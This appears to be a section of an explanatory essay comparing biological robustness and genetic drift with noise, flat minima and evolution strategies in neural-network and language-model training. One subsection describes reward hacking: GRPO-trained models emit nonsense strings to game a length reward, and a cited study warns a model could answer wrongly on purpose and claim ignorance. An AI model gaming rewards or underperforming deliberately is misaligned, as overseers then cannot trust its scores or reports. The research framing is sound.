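Neural networks can also evolve robustness if they copy themselves with errors. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network had a 100-bit genome that encoded its layers and training settings. The network learned to classify handwritten digits and to copy genomes, and its mistakes in copying its own genome became mutations in its offspring. Over the experiment, lethal mutations became rarer and mutational robustness rose. But the offspring did not inherit their parents' weights, the numbers that gradient descent adjusts. They learned their own from scratch, so the robustness that evolved was in the genome.

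Ordinary training has no copying step in which errors could accumulate. A million copies of a finished model are practically identical. Without noise, nothing makes gradient descent favor a broad minimum over a narrow one with slightly lower error, because each update depends only on the gradient of the error at the current parameters.

Adding noise to the parameters changes this. Suppose the training procedure adds an independent random number ε, with average 0 and variance σ², to each parameter before it calculates the error. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives:

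*L*(θ + ε) ≈ *L*(θ) + ε · ∇*L* + ½ εᵀ*H*ε

*H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which record how quickly the slopes change. Now average over the noise. The second term disappears, because each ε is positive as often as it is negative. In the third, products of different parameters' noise average to zero, and each parameter's own squared noise averages to σ². What remains is:

average error ≈ *L*(θ) + ½σ² × tr(*H*)

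The trace, tr(*H*), is the sum of the curvatures along all the parameters. A noisy procedure therefore favors parameters where both the error and the curvature are low. Suppose a narrow minimum has an error of 0.10 and a trace of 1,000, and a flat one has an error of 0.12 and a trace of 100. The penalties differ by 450σ², so the flat minimum is better when σ exceeds about 0.0067. The logarithm of a lineage's growth has a similar form, ln *w* − *U*(1 − ν). In both formulas, the penalty is the amount of noise multiplied by the design's sensitivity to it.

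Evolution strategies, which score noisy copies of a model, apply this penalty directly. Most training uses other kinds of noise, which act as partial substitutes.

Minibatch noise tends to move the parameters out of sharp minima, where the same displacement raises the error more than in flat ones. Unlike mutation, this noise stops if the model fits every training example perfectly and each example's gradient is zero, because every minibatch gradient is then zero too.

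The learning rate also limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. If the error along one parameter is ½*h*θ², where *h* is the curvature, each step with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − η*h*). When η*h* is greater than 2, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore makes minima with a curvature above 200 unstable. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that language models move from sharp regions toward flatter ones early in pretraining, and that large learning rates without enough warm-up often make this phase unstable. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that curvature also rises as training proceeds, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These findings need not conflict, since the first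 concerns only the early phase. Once a minimum is flat enough to be stable, large steps do not keep pushing toward flatter ones, whereas parameter noise would.

*Dropout* switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. The remaining units have to produce the answer, so the network cannot rely on any single unit. Switching off units is more like a mutation that disables a whole gene than like a small shift in every parameter. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that dropout makes networks learn redundant features, and that this redundancy makes their minima flat.

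Low-precision training stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory and computation. If the allowed values are a distance Δ apart, rounding moves each parameter by up to Δ/2, with a variance of about Δ²/12. If we treat the rounding errors as independent noise, the curvature penalty is Δ² × tr(*H*)/24. Halving the spacing cuts the penalty to a quarter, so it is substantial only when the rounding is coarse.

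Language models tolerate random changes to their parameters, and *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models tolerate them better. Under random changes, a model performs almost identically throughout a region around its trained parameters, and its abilities collapse outside that region. But the error rises sharply when the parameters change in the worst directions. The paper also reports that adversarial fine-tuning, further training meant to break a model's behavior, changes the parameters almost exactly in those directions. The average over random directions can therefore make a model look safer to modify than it is.

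This tolerance may come mainly from the volume of flat minima rather than from noise. A minimum that is twice as wide along each of *N* parameters fills 2ᴺ times the volume, so even a search with no preference for flatness is far more likely to end up in it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) discusses this "volume hypothesis" and finds support for it in several image tasks. Biologists have a comparable proposal, the intrinsic hypothesis, that robustness is a basic property of complex networks and doesn't need to be explained by selection. If explanations like these are right, mutational robustness is poor evidence about what kind of selection produced a system.

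AI systems that designed their own successors would not bring back the pressure to tolerate mutations either. Harris argues that symmetric random mutation is the wrong assumption for such systems, because they would make directed changes, and a successor might have little in common with its predecessor. In his model, a system's long-run success still depends on how well its descendants do, but this requires the ability to design good successors rather than the tolerance of random damage that a mutating organism needs.

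### Do flat minima explain why networks generalize?

Machine-learning researchers became interested in flat minima because of *generalization*, or performing well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber connected flatness with simplicity. If the error barely changes when the parameters change, a few digits per parameter are enough to describe the network, and networks with simpler descriptions tend to fit new data better.

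Some evidence links flatter minima to better generalization. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites practical work in which reaching flatter minima improved generalization, and studies that link several successful techniques, including SGD, to reduced sharpness. Fan and colleagues added mislabeled images to their training data and obtained networks that still fitted the correct examples but did badly on new ones. These networks almost always occupied much smaller regions of parameter space than normally trained ones.

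*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) attributes to Dinh and colleagues the objection that flatness can depend on which weights are used to express the same function. For example, a network might multiply its input by *a* and then by *b*, where the correct product is 1. With the error ½(*ab* − 1)², the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is *a*² + *b*². The settings *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 give a trace of 2, while *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1 give about 100. The second version is about 50 times sharper by this measure, but it generalizes equally well because it produces the same output for every input. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring curvature relative to the size of the weights. The objection also has less force for mutational robustness, because adding noise of a fixed size to the weights damages the second version more.

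Fan and colleagues raise a different problem. They trained networks on different amounts of data and compared their minima on the error surface of a small dataset. To estimate the size of each minimum, they moved the parameters in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the error passed a threshold. The networks trained on more data did much better on new images, but their minima were smaller and sharper than those of networks trained only on the small dataset. When the researchers varied the batch size instead, larger minima went with better accuracy, as is usual.

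Their explanation is that nearly all minima shrink as data accumulate, but those that generalize poorly shrink faster, so a good minimum that was once relatively sharp becomes one of the flatter ones available. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports further exceptions. Networks trained with methods meant to improve generalization, including one designed to find flat minima, often reached sharper minima, and those that did were sometimes also more robust.

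Flatness therefore seems to be a useful sign of generalization for comparing networks trained on the same data, but an unreliable one otherwise. It seems unlikely to be the basic explanation for generalization if the direction of the relationship depends on which training setting changes.

### Does tolerance of mutation bring tolerance of change?

Mutational robustness would tell us more about AI behavior if it usually came with environmental robustness. The *congruence hypothesis*, which Ancel and Fontana proposed in 2000, links the two. Organisms constantly face changes in temperature and other conditions, so selection for withstanding these changes is strong, whereas direct selection for withstanding mutations is usually weak. If the same mechanisms protect against both, organisms will acquire mutational robustness as a side effect.

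Ancel and Fontana studied RNA molecules, which fold into shapes. Heat can shake a molecule out of its usual shape, and a mutation can change which shape is usual. If both disturbances tend to lead to the same alternative shapes, a molecule that holds its shape in the heat will also hold it after many mutations.

Some experiments fit the hypothesis. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* (Butković, González and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which a virus of bacteria evolved under pulses of heat and also became more tolerant of mutation. The paper's own experiment compared a plant virus with a descendant that had adapted to one host species. The adapted strain scored 7.33 on a measure of how quickly and widely symptoms appeared, and the original scored 1.17. A mutagen cut the adapted strain's score by 82 percent, and its performance also varied more than the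 original's across four temperature regimes.

They report no significant effect of the mutagen on the original strain, but that strain's score also fell by about 71 percent, from 1.17 to 0.33. With 12 plants per group and such a low starting score, the experiment had little chance of detecting a loss. The contrast between the two significance tests therefore makes the evidence that adaptation made the virus narrower look stronger than it is.

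Broader surveys give conflicting evidence on whether congruence explains genetic robustness. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, found that yeast genes that protect against environmental or random disturbances also protect against mutations, and do so about equally well. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* (2007), which examined gene activity, found patterns of genetic robustness that congruence alone could not explain. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* (2020) used computer models of bacterial metabolism to test whether bacteria that can grow on many food sources lose less when genes fail, as congruence would predict. It concluded that this flexibility does not explain their robustness. However, the ability to use many foods is only one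 form of environmental robustness, and heat tolerance might give a different result.

Kucharavy and colleagues tested this directly in neural networks by training them to recognize eight of the ten digits and then corrupting 10, 25 or 50 percent of the input. Networks in flatter minima performed better on the corrupted input. But they did no better on the two digits missing from their training, and they learned those digits no faster than their better performance on the other eight would explain. Differences in training could also explain the flat networks' advantage on corrupted input, because they had trained with dropout on their inputs as well as on their internal units. This meant they had trained on incomplete images, while the sharp networks had not.

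We can expect tolerance of changes to a network's weights to carry over, to some extent, to changes in its inputs. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to those weights. A network that tolerated every small change to its first-layer weights on every example would therefore also tolerate small changes to its inputs. Random noise does not establish tolerance of every small change, because it mostly misses the most harmful ones. The argument also covers only inputs close to the training examples, such as a slightly blurred digit, and gives no reason to expect good behavior in a situation unlike any in training.

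### Who sets the amount of noise?

Selection also affects mutation rates, because organisms inherit the machinery that copies their genes. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used digital organisms to test whether selection arrives at the rate that produces the best adaptation over time. They first ran populations for about 15,000 generations at each of 15 fixed mutation rates. A rate of about 4.6 mutations per genome gave the highest final fitness.

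They then let the rate evolve, starting from 10 in some populations and 0.001 in others. In both cases it ended far below the best fixed rate of 4.6, even though the populations that started at 10 passed through that rate on the way down. On a scale where each unit is a factor of ten, final fitness was 14.45 at the best fixed rate, but 4.61 and 1.23 in the populations whose rates could evolve.

Selection favored short-term fitness over long-term adaptation because harmful mutations reduce fitness at once, while rare helpful ones may take many generations to appear. When organisms with the best long-term mutation rate competed against otherwise identical ones that never mutated, the non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. In simpler landscapes with no valleys between peaks, or only narrow ones, mutation rates evolved to nearly the best value. Wide valleys prevented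 this because the mutants needed to cross them take a long time to appear.

Lineages can also deal with copying errors by making fewer of them, which weakens selection for mutational robustness. In Shvartzman and Ram's experiment, the average mutation rate fell 175-fold, to 0.04 mutations per copy. At that rate, the robust type in the worked example would gain only about 2 percent from its robustness.

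Developers can choose batch sizes, learning rates and dropout by comparing finished training runs, so they can keep a noisy setting that slows early progress if it gives a better model at the end. Selection failed to do this in Clune and colleagues' rugged landscapes. Clune and colleagues also suggest that engineers who use evolutionary methods on hard problems will often do better with a high, fixed mutation rate than with one that evolves. But if less noise gives a better score on their tests, developers can reduce it, which weakens the pressure toward flat minima.

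## What happens when a language model is trained by mutation and selection?

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with billions of parameters by evolution strategies (ES), which score random changes to the parameters instead of calculating gradients. Several studies compare ES with a gradient-based method, using the same starting model and reward. These studies are the closest thing to a controlled test of whether the search method affects the resulting design. The two methods usually reach similar accuracy but change the parameters in very different ways. It is less clear whether ES makes a model more hedged.

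The gradient-based method is usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then uses gradients to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

### One step of an evolution strategy

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version of ES with a population of only 30. Each step works like this:

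1. Make 30 copies of the current model, the parent, and add random noise to every parameter of every copy. The noise in copy *i* is σε*ᵢ*, where ε*ᵢ* is a list of random numbers with average 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise.
2. Have each copy answer the training questions, always choosing the most probable next token, and record its reward, *Rᵢ*.
3. Subtract the average reward of the 30 copies from each *Rᵢ* and divide by their standard deviation. The result is a weight, *Zᵢ*, which is positive for copies that did better than average and negative for the others.
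4. Move the parent by α × (1/30) × Σ *Zᵢ*ε*ᵢ*, where α is the step size.
5. Discard the copies and start again from the new parent.

Suppose there are only three copies, scoring 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. Their weights are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the parent moves toward the third copy and away from the first. The parent would make the same move even if it scored 0.60, higher than any of the copies.

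That situation is common in practice. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters on small sudoku puzzles and arithmetic problems. Partway through training, almost none of the copies did better than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. With billions of parameters, all the random changes have nearly the same length, so they do about the same amount of general damage. The remaining differences in reward still contain information about which directions are better.

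A population of 30 gives a very poor estimate of the gradient. Dailey and colleagues calculate that for every unit the parent moves in the useful direction, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. Training still works because the model tolerates most of this irrelevant movement. When they instead moved the parent a short way toward only the best of the 30 copies, it improved less than with the weighted average.

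ES differs from natural selection in this respect because, at every step, it applies the opposite of unsuccessful mutations to the model. An organism can inherit a successful ancestor's mutation, but it can't inherit the opposite of an unsuccessful relative's mutation.

### Scoring a cloud instead of a point

The algorithm never uses the parent's own reward. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, drew attention to what this implies. ES climbs the function

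*J*(θ) = average of *R*(θ + σε) over random ε

Evolution strategies (ES) maximize the average reward of noisy copies centered on the parent. This average includes the curvature penalty, so ES should favor flat regions.

Lehman and colleagues illustrated this with two-parameter landscapes. In one, they cut the top of a hill down to zero reward, leaving a rewarding ring around a hole. With large noise, ES put the parent in the middle of the hole, where its own reward was lowest, because most of its copies then landed on the ring. In another landscape, reward rose along a narrowing path. ES with large noise stopped partway, while an ordinary gradient method followed the path to the end. Going further would have raised the parent's own reward, but more of its copies would have fallen off the path.

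They then trained networks of about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and a genetic algorithm. In each generation, the genetic algorithm kept the best 5 percent of about 12,500 networks and mutated them to produce the next. They then added noise to the parameters of ten finished networks from each method, all with similar scores. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others did.

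The genetic algorithm is closer to natural selection than ES is, but it produced the least robust networks. They were the least robust even when Lehman and colleagues tested them with mutations of the size they had evolved under, about a ninth the size of the noise in ES. Larger mutations had made the genetic algorithm unstable because they ruined too many good networks. The gradient method produced the second most robust networks, although it adds no random changes to the parameters. These results suggest that the ES networks were robust because ES averages over large noise, and that mutation and selection alone don't produce robustness.

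Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) doubt that the cloud makes much difference in large networks. In *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, they prove that as the number of parameters grows, ES approaches a standard method of estimating gradients from small changes. If the noise is small compared with the features of the reward landscape, improving the cloud's average reward is practically the same as improving the reward at its center.

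For language models, the noise is sometimes larger. Dailey and colleagues found that late in sudoku training, noise of the size used in training lowered the reward by several standard deviations. Even when the loss is large, the curvature penalty changes the direction of ES only where some regions are flatter than others. If the landscape curves equally at every nearby point, every possible parent loses the same amount, and the best direction is unchanged.

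The sudoku model also became more sensitive to noise as ES training went on. The same noise had hardly changed the original model's average reward, but that model was worse at sudoku, so its reward had less room to fall. The comparison therefore does not prove that ES made the model fragile, though it does show that a skill learned through ES can still be easy to disrupt.

### Accuracy depends on who runs the comparison

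Qiu and colleagues mainly tested ES on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, solved 31.2 percent of the problems before this training. It solved 66.8 percent after ES and 52.8 or 54.2 percent after GRPO, depending on how many answers GRPO compared at a time. The other six models they tested also solved more problems after ES than after GRPO.

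Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of ES but took GRPO from a separate software library. They tested two models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Both studies trained these two models on Countdown:

| Model | Study | Accuracy after ES | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
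| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 13.9–14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 13.0–14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO results differ much more between the studies than the ES results do, so much of the advantage of ES in the earlier study seems to come from weak GRPO runs. Yet Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model and used the same settings for all their ES runs.

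### Did noise prevent reward hacking?

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers. For "Name one primary color," the target might be "Red," and the reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to the target's. This made reward hacking possible, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. GRPO runs often include a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior. When this penalty was zero or very small, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with ES reached similar rewards without the penalty and did not produce such strings.

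They suggest that a hacked solution is usually surrounded by models that score badly, so the cloud's average would be low. More generally, they propose that noise in the parameters smooths a jagged reward landscape, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

They also mention an explanation that doesn't depend on the cloud. GRPO explores by picking tokens at random, so it can pick a nonsense symbol that earns a high reward and then make that symbol more likely. The ES copies always choose their most probable token. If this explains the result, the source of the randomness matters more than whether the neighboring models do well.

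Noise should also give little protection against a hack that is easy to carry out, because most of the noisy copies can do it too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used ES to train models to report whether they knew an answer. They warn that if the reward depends only on whether this report matches the answer's correctness, a model can earn it by answering wrongly on purpose and always claiming ignorance. Small changes to the parameters would probably not disrupt such a simple strategy. To remove the incentive, they also rewarded correct answers.

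### Similar skills, very different changes

Abdi and colleagues found that ES damaged abilities the model already had. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10 percent from its best level under ES, and it kept falling after about 200 steps, when Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO.

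GRPO left about 95 percent of the parameters almost unchanged, with shifts of less than a millionth. ES changed nearly all of them, and its overall change was about 1,000 times as large. Abdi and colleagues conclude that these large, widespread changes explain the forgetting, but they tested only one model and one earlier ability.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. When the model was trained on each task separately, 300 steps of ES gave accuracy 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points higher than GRPO. They then trained the model on all four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps for each. The effects on other abilities were mixed. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under ES and rose to 78.3 percent under GRPO, but its score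 on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

They explain the size of the ES changes as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the reward, so the weights *Zᵢ* are unrelated to the noise in those directions. Each step then moves every parameter by a random amount with variance α²/*N*, where *N* is the number of copies. After *T* steps with *d* parameters, the expected squared distance from the start is:

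squared distance ≈ α² × *T* × *d* / *N*

In their experiment, α was 0.00075, *N* was 30 and *d* was about 4 billion. After 100 steps, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.28. After 400 steps, it gives a distance of 173, and they measured 173.00. GRPO moved the model only 1.84 in 400 steps. The formula matches the measurements without including anything about the tasks, so almost all the movement under ES had little to do with learning them.

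Hoy and colleagues also mixed the parameters of the two trained models in different proportions, and accuracy did not collapse at any proportion they tried. If the models had been on separate peaks, the mixtures should have fallen in the valley of low accuracy between them. Both methods seem to have found the same broad region, though GRPO stayed close to the starting point and ES moved far from it in directions that hardly affected the trained tasks.

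Whether this wandering causes forgetting is disputed. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained four models on two large collections of math problems. ES moved the models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but they largely kept their other abilities. Ba and colleagues suggest that the earlier model forgot because it had overfitted its small training set of 200 examples. This is plausible, and Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 examples per task. They found that 300 steps per task damaged earlier skills much more than 100 steps did, but either overfitting or wandering could explain this. Varying the number of examples while keeping the number of steps fixed would help separate the two explanations.

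### One good answer or many possible ones

The result that looks most like hedging concerns the variety of a model's answers. Ba and colleagues measured how often a model was right on a single attempt, and how often at least one of 32 attempts was right. These are the averages over six tests for the three models they trained on grade-school math:

| Model | Attempts | Before training | After GRPO | After ES |
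|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |

GRPO did better with a single attempt, and ES did better with 32 attempts. Ba and colleagues cite *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) for a similar pattern. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that have already earned rewards, so rarer correct answers become harder to find.

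The ES models therefore traded some first-attempt accuracy for a wider range of useful answers, which fits the definition of a hedged design. But much of that range came from earlier training, which used gradients. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ES raised the 32-attempt score by only 0.1 points while GRPO lowered it by 1.5, so the difference arose almost entirely because GRPO narrowed the model's range of answers.

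### What ES leaves out of evolution

ES has no separate lineages. At every step, the 30 copies contribute to a single parent and then disappear, so two designs can't coexist long enough to specialize or for one to replace the other. A copy's rank among the others determines how much it contributes, but the copies don't compete for resources, and one copy can't change the questions another has to answer.

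The experimenters also define fitness by choosing the reward and the training questions, and they set the amount of noise, whereas a bacterium's fitness depends on conditions that nobody chose and that other organisms keep changing. These experiments also began with models that gradient descent had already trained on huge amounts of text. A few hundred steps of ES can show how random search modifies such a model, but not what it would build from scratch.

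### Does the search method change the design?

The search method changes the design even when the reward stays the same. The clearest effect is on the parameters, with weaker evidence for effects on forgetting and the variety of answers. Some of these differences may arise because ES maximizes the average reward of many noisy copies of a model, while GRPO maximizes the average reward of answers sampled from one model. Replacing gradients with random changes does not reliably produce a hedged design, since the genetic algorithm produced fragile networks. Knowing which variations a training method averages over seems more useful for predicting hedging than knowing whether it calculates a gradient.

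## Do chance and population structure shape trained models as they shape species?

In small populations, chance can overwhelm selection, so slightly better genes often disappear and slightly worse ones often take over. A species may therefore carry spare parts and imperfections that selection never favored. Training is also noisy, which in some ways resembles the effect of a small population. But developers choose the amount of noise and usually reduce it during a run. They also copy one finished model many times, whereas the members of a species differ from each other, which gives the species some of its protection.

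### Why small advantages get lost

*Genetic drift* is change in how common gene variants are, caused by chance in which organisms reproduce. In an example from Kucharavy and colleagues, a forest fire kills the deer that carry a mutation for digesting grass better, and the population loses the mutation. The amount of drift depends on the *effective population size*, the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. It is almost always smaller than the actual number of individuals. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) gives effective sizes from about 10,000 to a billion across species.

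Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to every member of a population. In a diploid species, each individual has two copies of every gene, so the mutation starts as one copy among 2*N*. Suppose that each copy raises fitness by a small amount *s*, and that the actual and effective population sizes are both *N*. Then:

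chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s* / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

A neutral mutation, which has no effect on fitness, has a 1/(2*N*) chance of spreading to the whole population, because each of the 2*N* gene copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. Dividing the chance for a mutation that affects fitness by this neutral chance gives 4*Ns* / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)). The table shows this ratio for mutations that change fitness by 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percent.

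| Effective population size | 4*Ns* for the helpful mutation | Helpful mutation's chance, relative to neutral | Harmful mutation's chance, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 times | 0.8 times |
| 10 million | 400 | 400 times | practically zero |

In the smaller population, the helpful mutation is only about one and a half times as likely to spread as the harmful one, but in the larger population, the harmful one has almost no chance of spreading compared with the helpful one. Selection generally has little influence on mutations whose effects are much smaller than 1 divided by the effective population size.

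This sets a limit on improvement that biologists call the *drift barrier*. As a trait gets better, the remaining improvements get smaller, until they are too small for selection to preserve. Mutation rates may be an example, since selection tends to lower them until a further reduction hardly matters. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that mutation rates fall as effective population size rises, roughly in inverse proportion over a thousandfold range. This is only a correlation, and species with large populations also differ in other ways, such as body size.

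Even a mutation with a fairly large advantage is usually lost while it is rare. Kimura's formula gives a mutation with a 1 percent advantage about a 2 percent chance of spreading through a large population. Otwinowski and LaMont use a different model of reproduction and put the chance at 1 percent. They recommend that designers of optimization algorithms leave out this kind of randomness because it wastes computation.

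### Leftovers that look like precautions

A duplicate gene that lowers fitness by a thousandth of a percent would almost never spread through a population of ten million, but in a population of 10,000 it would spread about 80 percent as often as a neutral mutation. An organism might therefore carry a second copy of a gene only because the harm was too small for selection to remove it. A biologist who disabled one of the two copies and found the organism healthy might wrongly conclude that selection had favored a backup.

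Selection also needs time. If one bacterium in a million is dormant, the population grows about a millionth more slowly. Even without drift, a rival strain with no dormant cells would need about nine million generations to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent. The *E. coli* populations grown without antibiotics had only 50,000 generations to lose their persisters. If their persisters were that rare, it isn't surprising that most of the populations kept them.

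Organisms can also become more complicated without working better. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) describes a theory from 1999 of how complexity can arise through non-adaptive steps. Suppose a protein works well alone, and a second protein happens to start sticking to it. A later mutation makes the first protein unstable by itself, but does no harm because the second one holds it together. The cell now needs both proteins to do what one did before.

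*Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* argues that each new protection shields older parts of the organism from the effects of damage. Selection on those parts then weakens, and they decay until the organism depends on the new protection. An organism with several layers of protection may therefore be less secure than the number of layers suggests.

An experiment with bacteria fits this account. Researchers deleted the system that repairs mismatches in newly copied DNA, and the bacteria soon evolved lower mutation rates by other routes. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* takes this as a sign that those routes had considerable room for improvement. We would expect this if the repair system had made improvements elsewhere less valuable.

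None of this shows that most biological reserves are leftovers. Drift is a poor explanation for a reserve that substantially reduces fitness in a large population. A desert plant that holds back a tenth of its seed in good years gives up far more than a thousandth of a percent of its immediate reproduction, so the dormant seed probably brings some benefit. The useful examples for the argument from organisms to AI are therefore those where biologists have measured the reserve's disadvantage and know roughly how large the population has been.

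### Robustness from small populations

Small populations can also evolve designs that resist drift. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, proposed that this happens because small populations cannot keep small improvements. A population might climb one fitness peak through many small improvements and a lower peak through a few large ones. On the higher peak, a small population keeps losing its gains because selection is too weak to remove mutations that undo one small step. On the lower peak, nearly every harmful mutation is bad enough for selection to remove.

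In their mathematical model, populations below this size mostly end up on the lower peak:

critical size = 1 + (*n* − 1) × ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

Here *n* is the number of small steps up the higher peak, ε is the difference in height between the peaks, and κ is the rate of helpful mutations divided by their average benefit. If ε and κ are both 0.01, the critical size is about 231 for a peak with two steps and about 922 for one with five. If the lower peak is much worse, only very small populations settle there.

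They tested the idea on self-copying computer programs in a system called Avida. They evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 programs for 100,000 generations. They took the most common program from each population and generated every possible single mutation of it. To measure resistance to drift, they put copies of each of these common programs into ten new populations of 50 and let them evolve for 1,000 generations. They also repeated the original small-population experiment while preventing harmful mutations. The table gives the medians.

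| | Small populations | Large populations | Small populations without harmful mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final fitness, relative to the ancestor | 1.85 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Share of mutations that lower fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% | 19% |
| Fitness lost in the drift test | 1% | 6% | 5% |

Programs from ordinary small populations were less fit than those from large populations but lost much less fitness to drift. When harmful mutations were impossible, the small populations reached the same fitness as the large ones, and their programs became nearly as vulnerable to drift. This suggests that harmful mutations, rather than a shortage of helpful ones, had kept the small populations from reaching higher fitness peaks. When LaBar and Adami compared programs of equal fitness, those from small populations still had fewer slightly harmful mutations, so they were not just lower on the same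 peaks.

Programs from small populations became tougher because those populations could not stay on the fragile peaks. They did not outcompete fragile rivals, as the robust programs did in the experiments on high mutation rates, although their lower fitness and greater toughness make them look hedged. They were also not tougher by every measure. An average mutation left programs from small and large populations with almost the same share of their fitness, 0.612 and 0.611. Programs from small populations had more harmless mutations, but also more that did serious damage.

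The result depends on a landscape with several peaks, paths between them, and more paths to the fragile peaks than to the robust ones. LaBar and Adami suggest that bacteria living inside other organisms, and RNA viruses, may meet these conditions because their populations pass through severe bottlenecks. They note that no one had yet systematically compared how different organisms respond to strong drift.

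### Training noise as temperature

Physics offers a way to compare drift with training noise. A cold object stays in its lowest-energy states, but as it warms it spends more time in high-energy states, especially if there are many of them. *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) showed that some standard models of evolution have the same mathematics. The logarithm of fitness corresponds to negative energy and population size to the inverse of temperature, so a small population behaves like a hot object.

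*Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives a version of the result for populations in which mutations are rare. If mutation favors no genotype over another, then after a very long time:

chance of a genotype with fitness *w* is proportional to *w*^(2*N*)

Suppose that only one genotype produces a narrow design, while 1,000 genotypes produce a loose design whose fitness is 0.1 percent lower. With an effective population size of 1,000, the population is about 135 times as likely to have the loose design as the narrow one. At 10,000, it is about 500,000 times as likely to have the narrow one. When chance is strong relative to selection, evolution therefore favors designs that many genotypes can produce, even if those designs are slightly less fit. This resembles the volume hypothesis about flat minima in neural networks.

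In SGD, the corresponding temperature depends on the learning rate η divided by the batch size *B*. Call the variance of a parameter's gradient across single examples *C*. Averaging over a batch reduces this variance to *C*/*B*. Each update multiplies the gradient by η, so it adds noise with variance η²*C*/*B* to the parameter. With a smaller learning rate, training needs more steps to move the same distance down a slope, in proportion to 1/η. Over that distance, the total noise is therefore:

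variance from noise ≈ *C* × η/*B*

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves this total unchanged, while doubling only the learning rate doubles it. Large batches and low learning rates therefore correspond to large populations. Kucharavy and colleagues similarly treat the effect of population size in their evolutionary procedure as noise added to SGD. They also cite work in which adding artificial noise to large-batch training recovered the generalization that small batches give.

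*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* argues that population size can stand in for inverse temperature only while the environment is fixed. It also notes that Sella and Hirsh's model ignores interactions between mutations.

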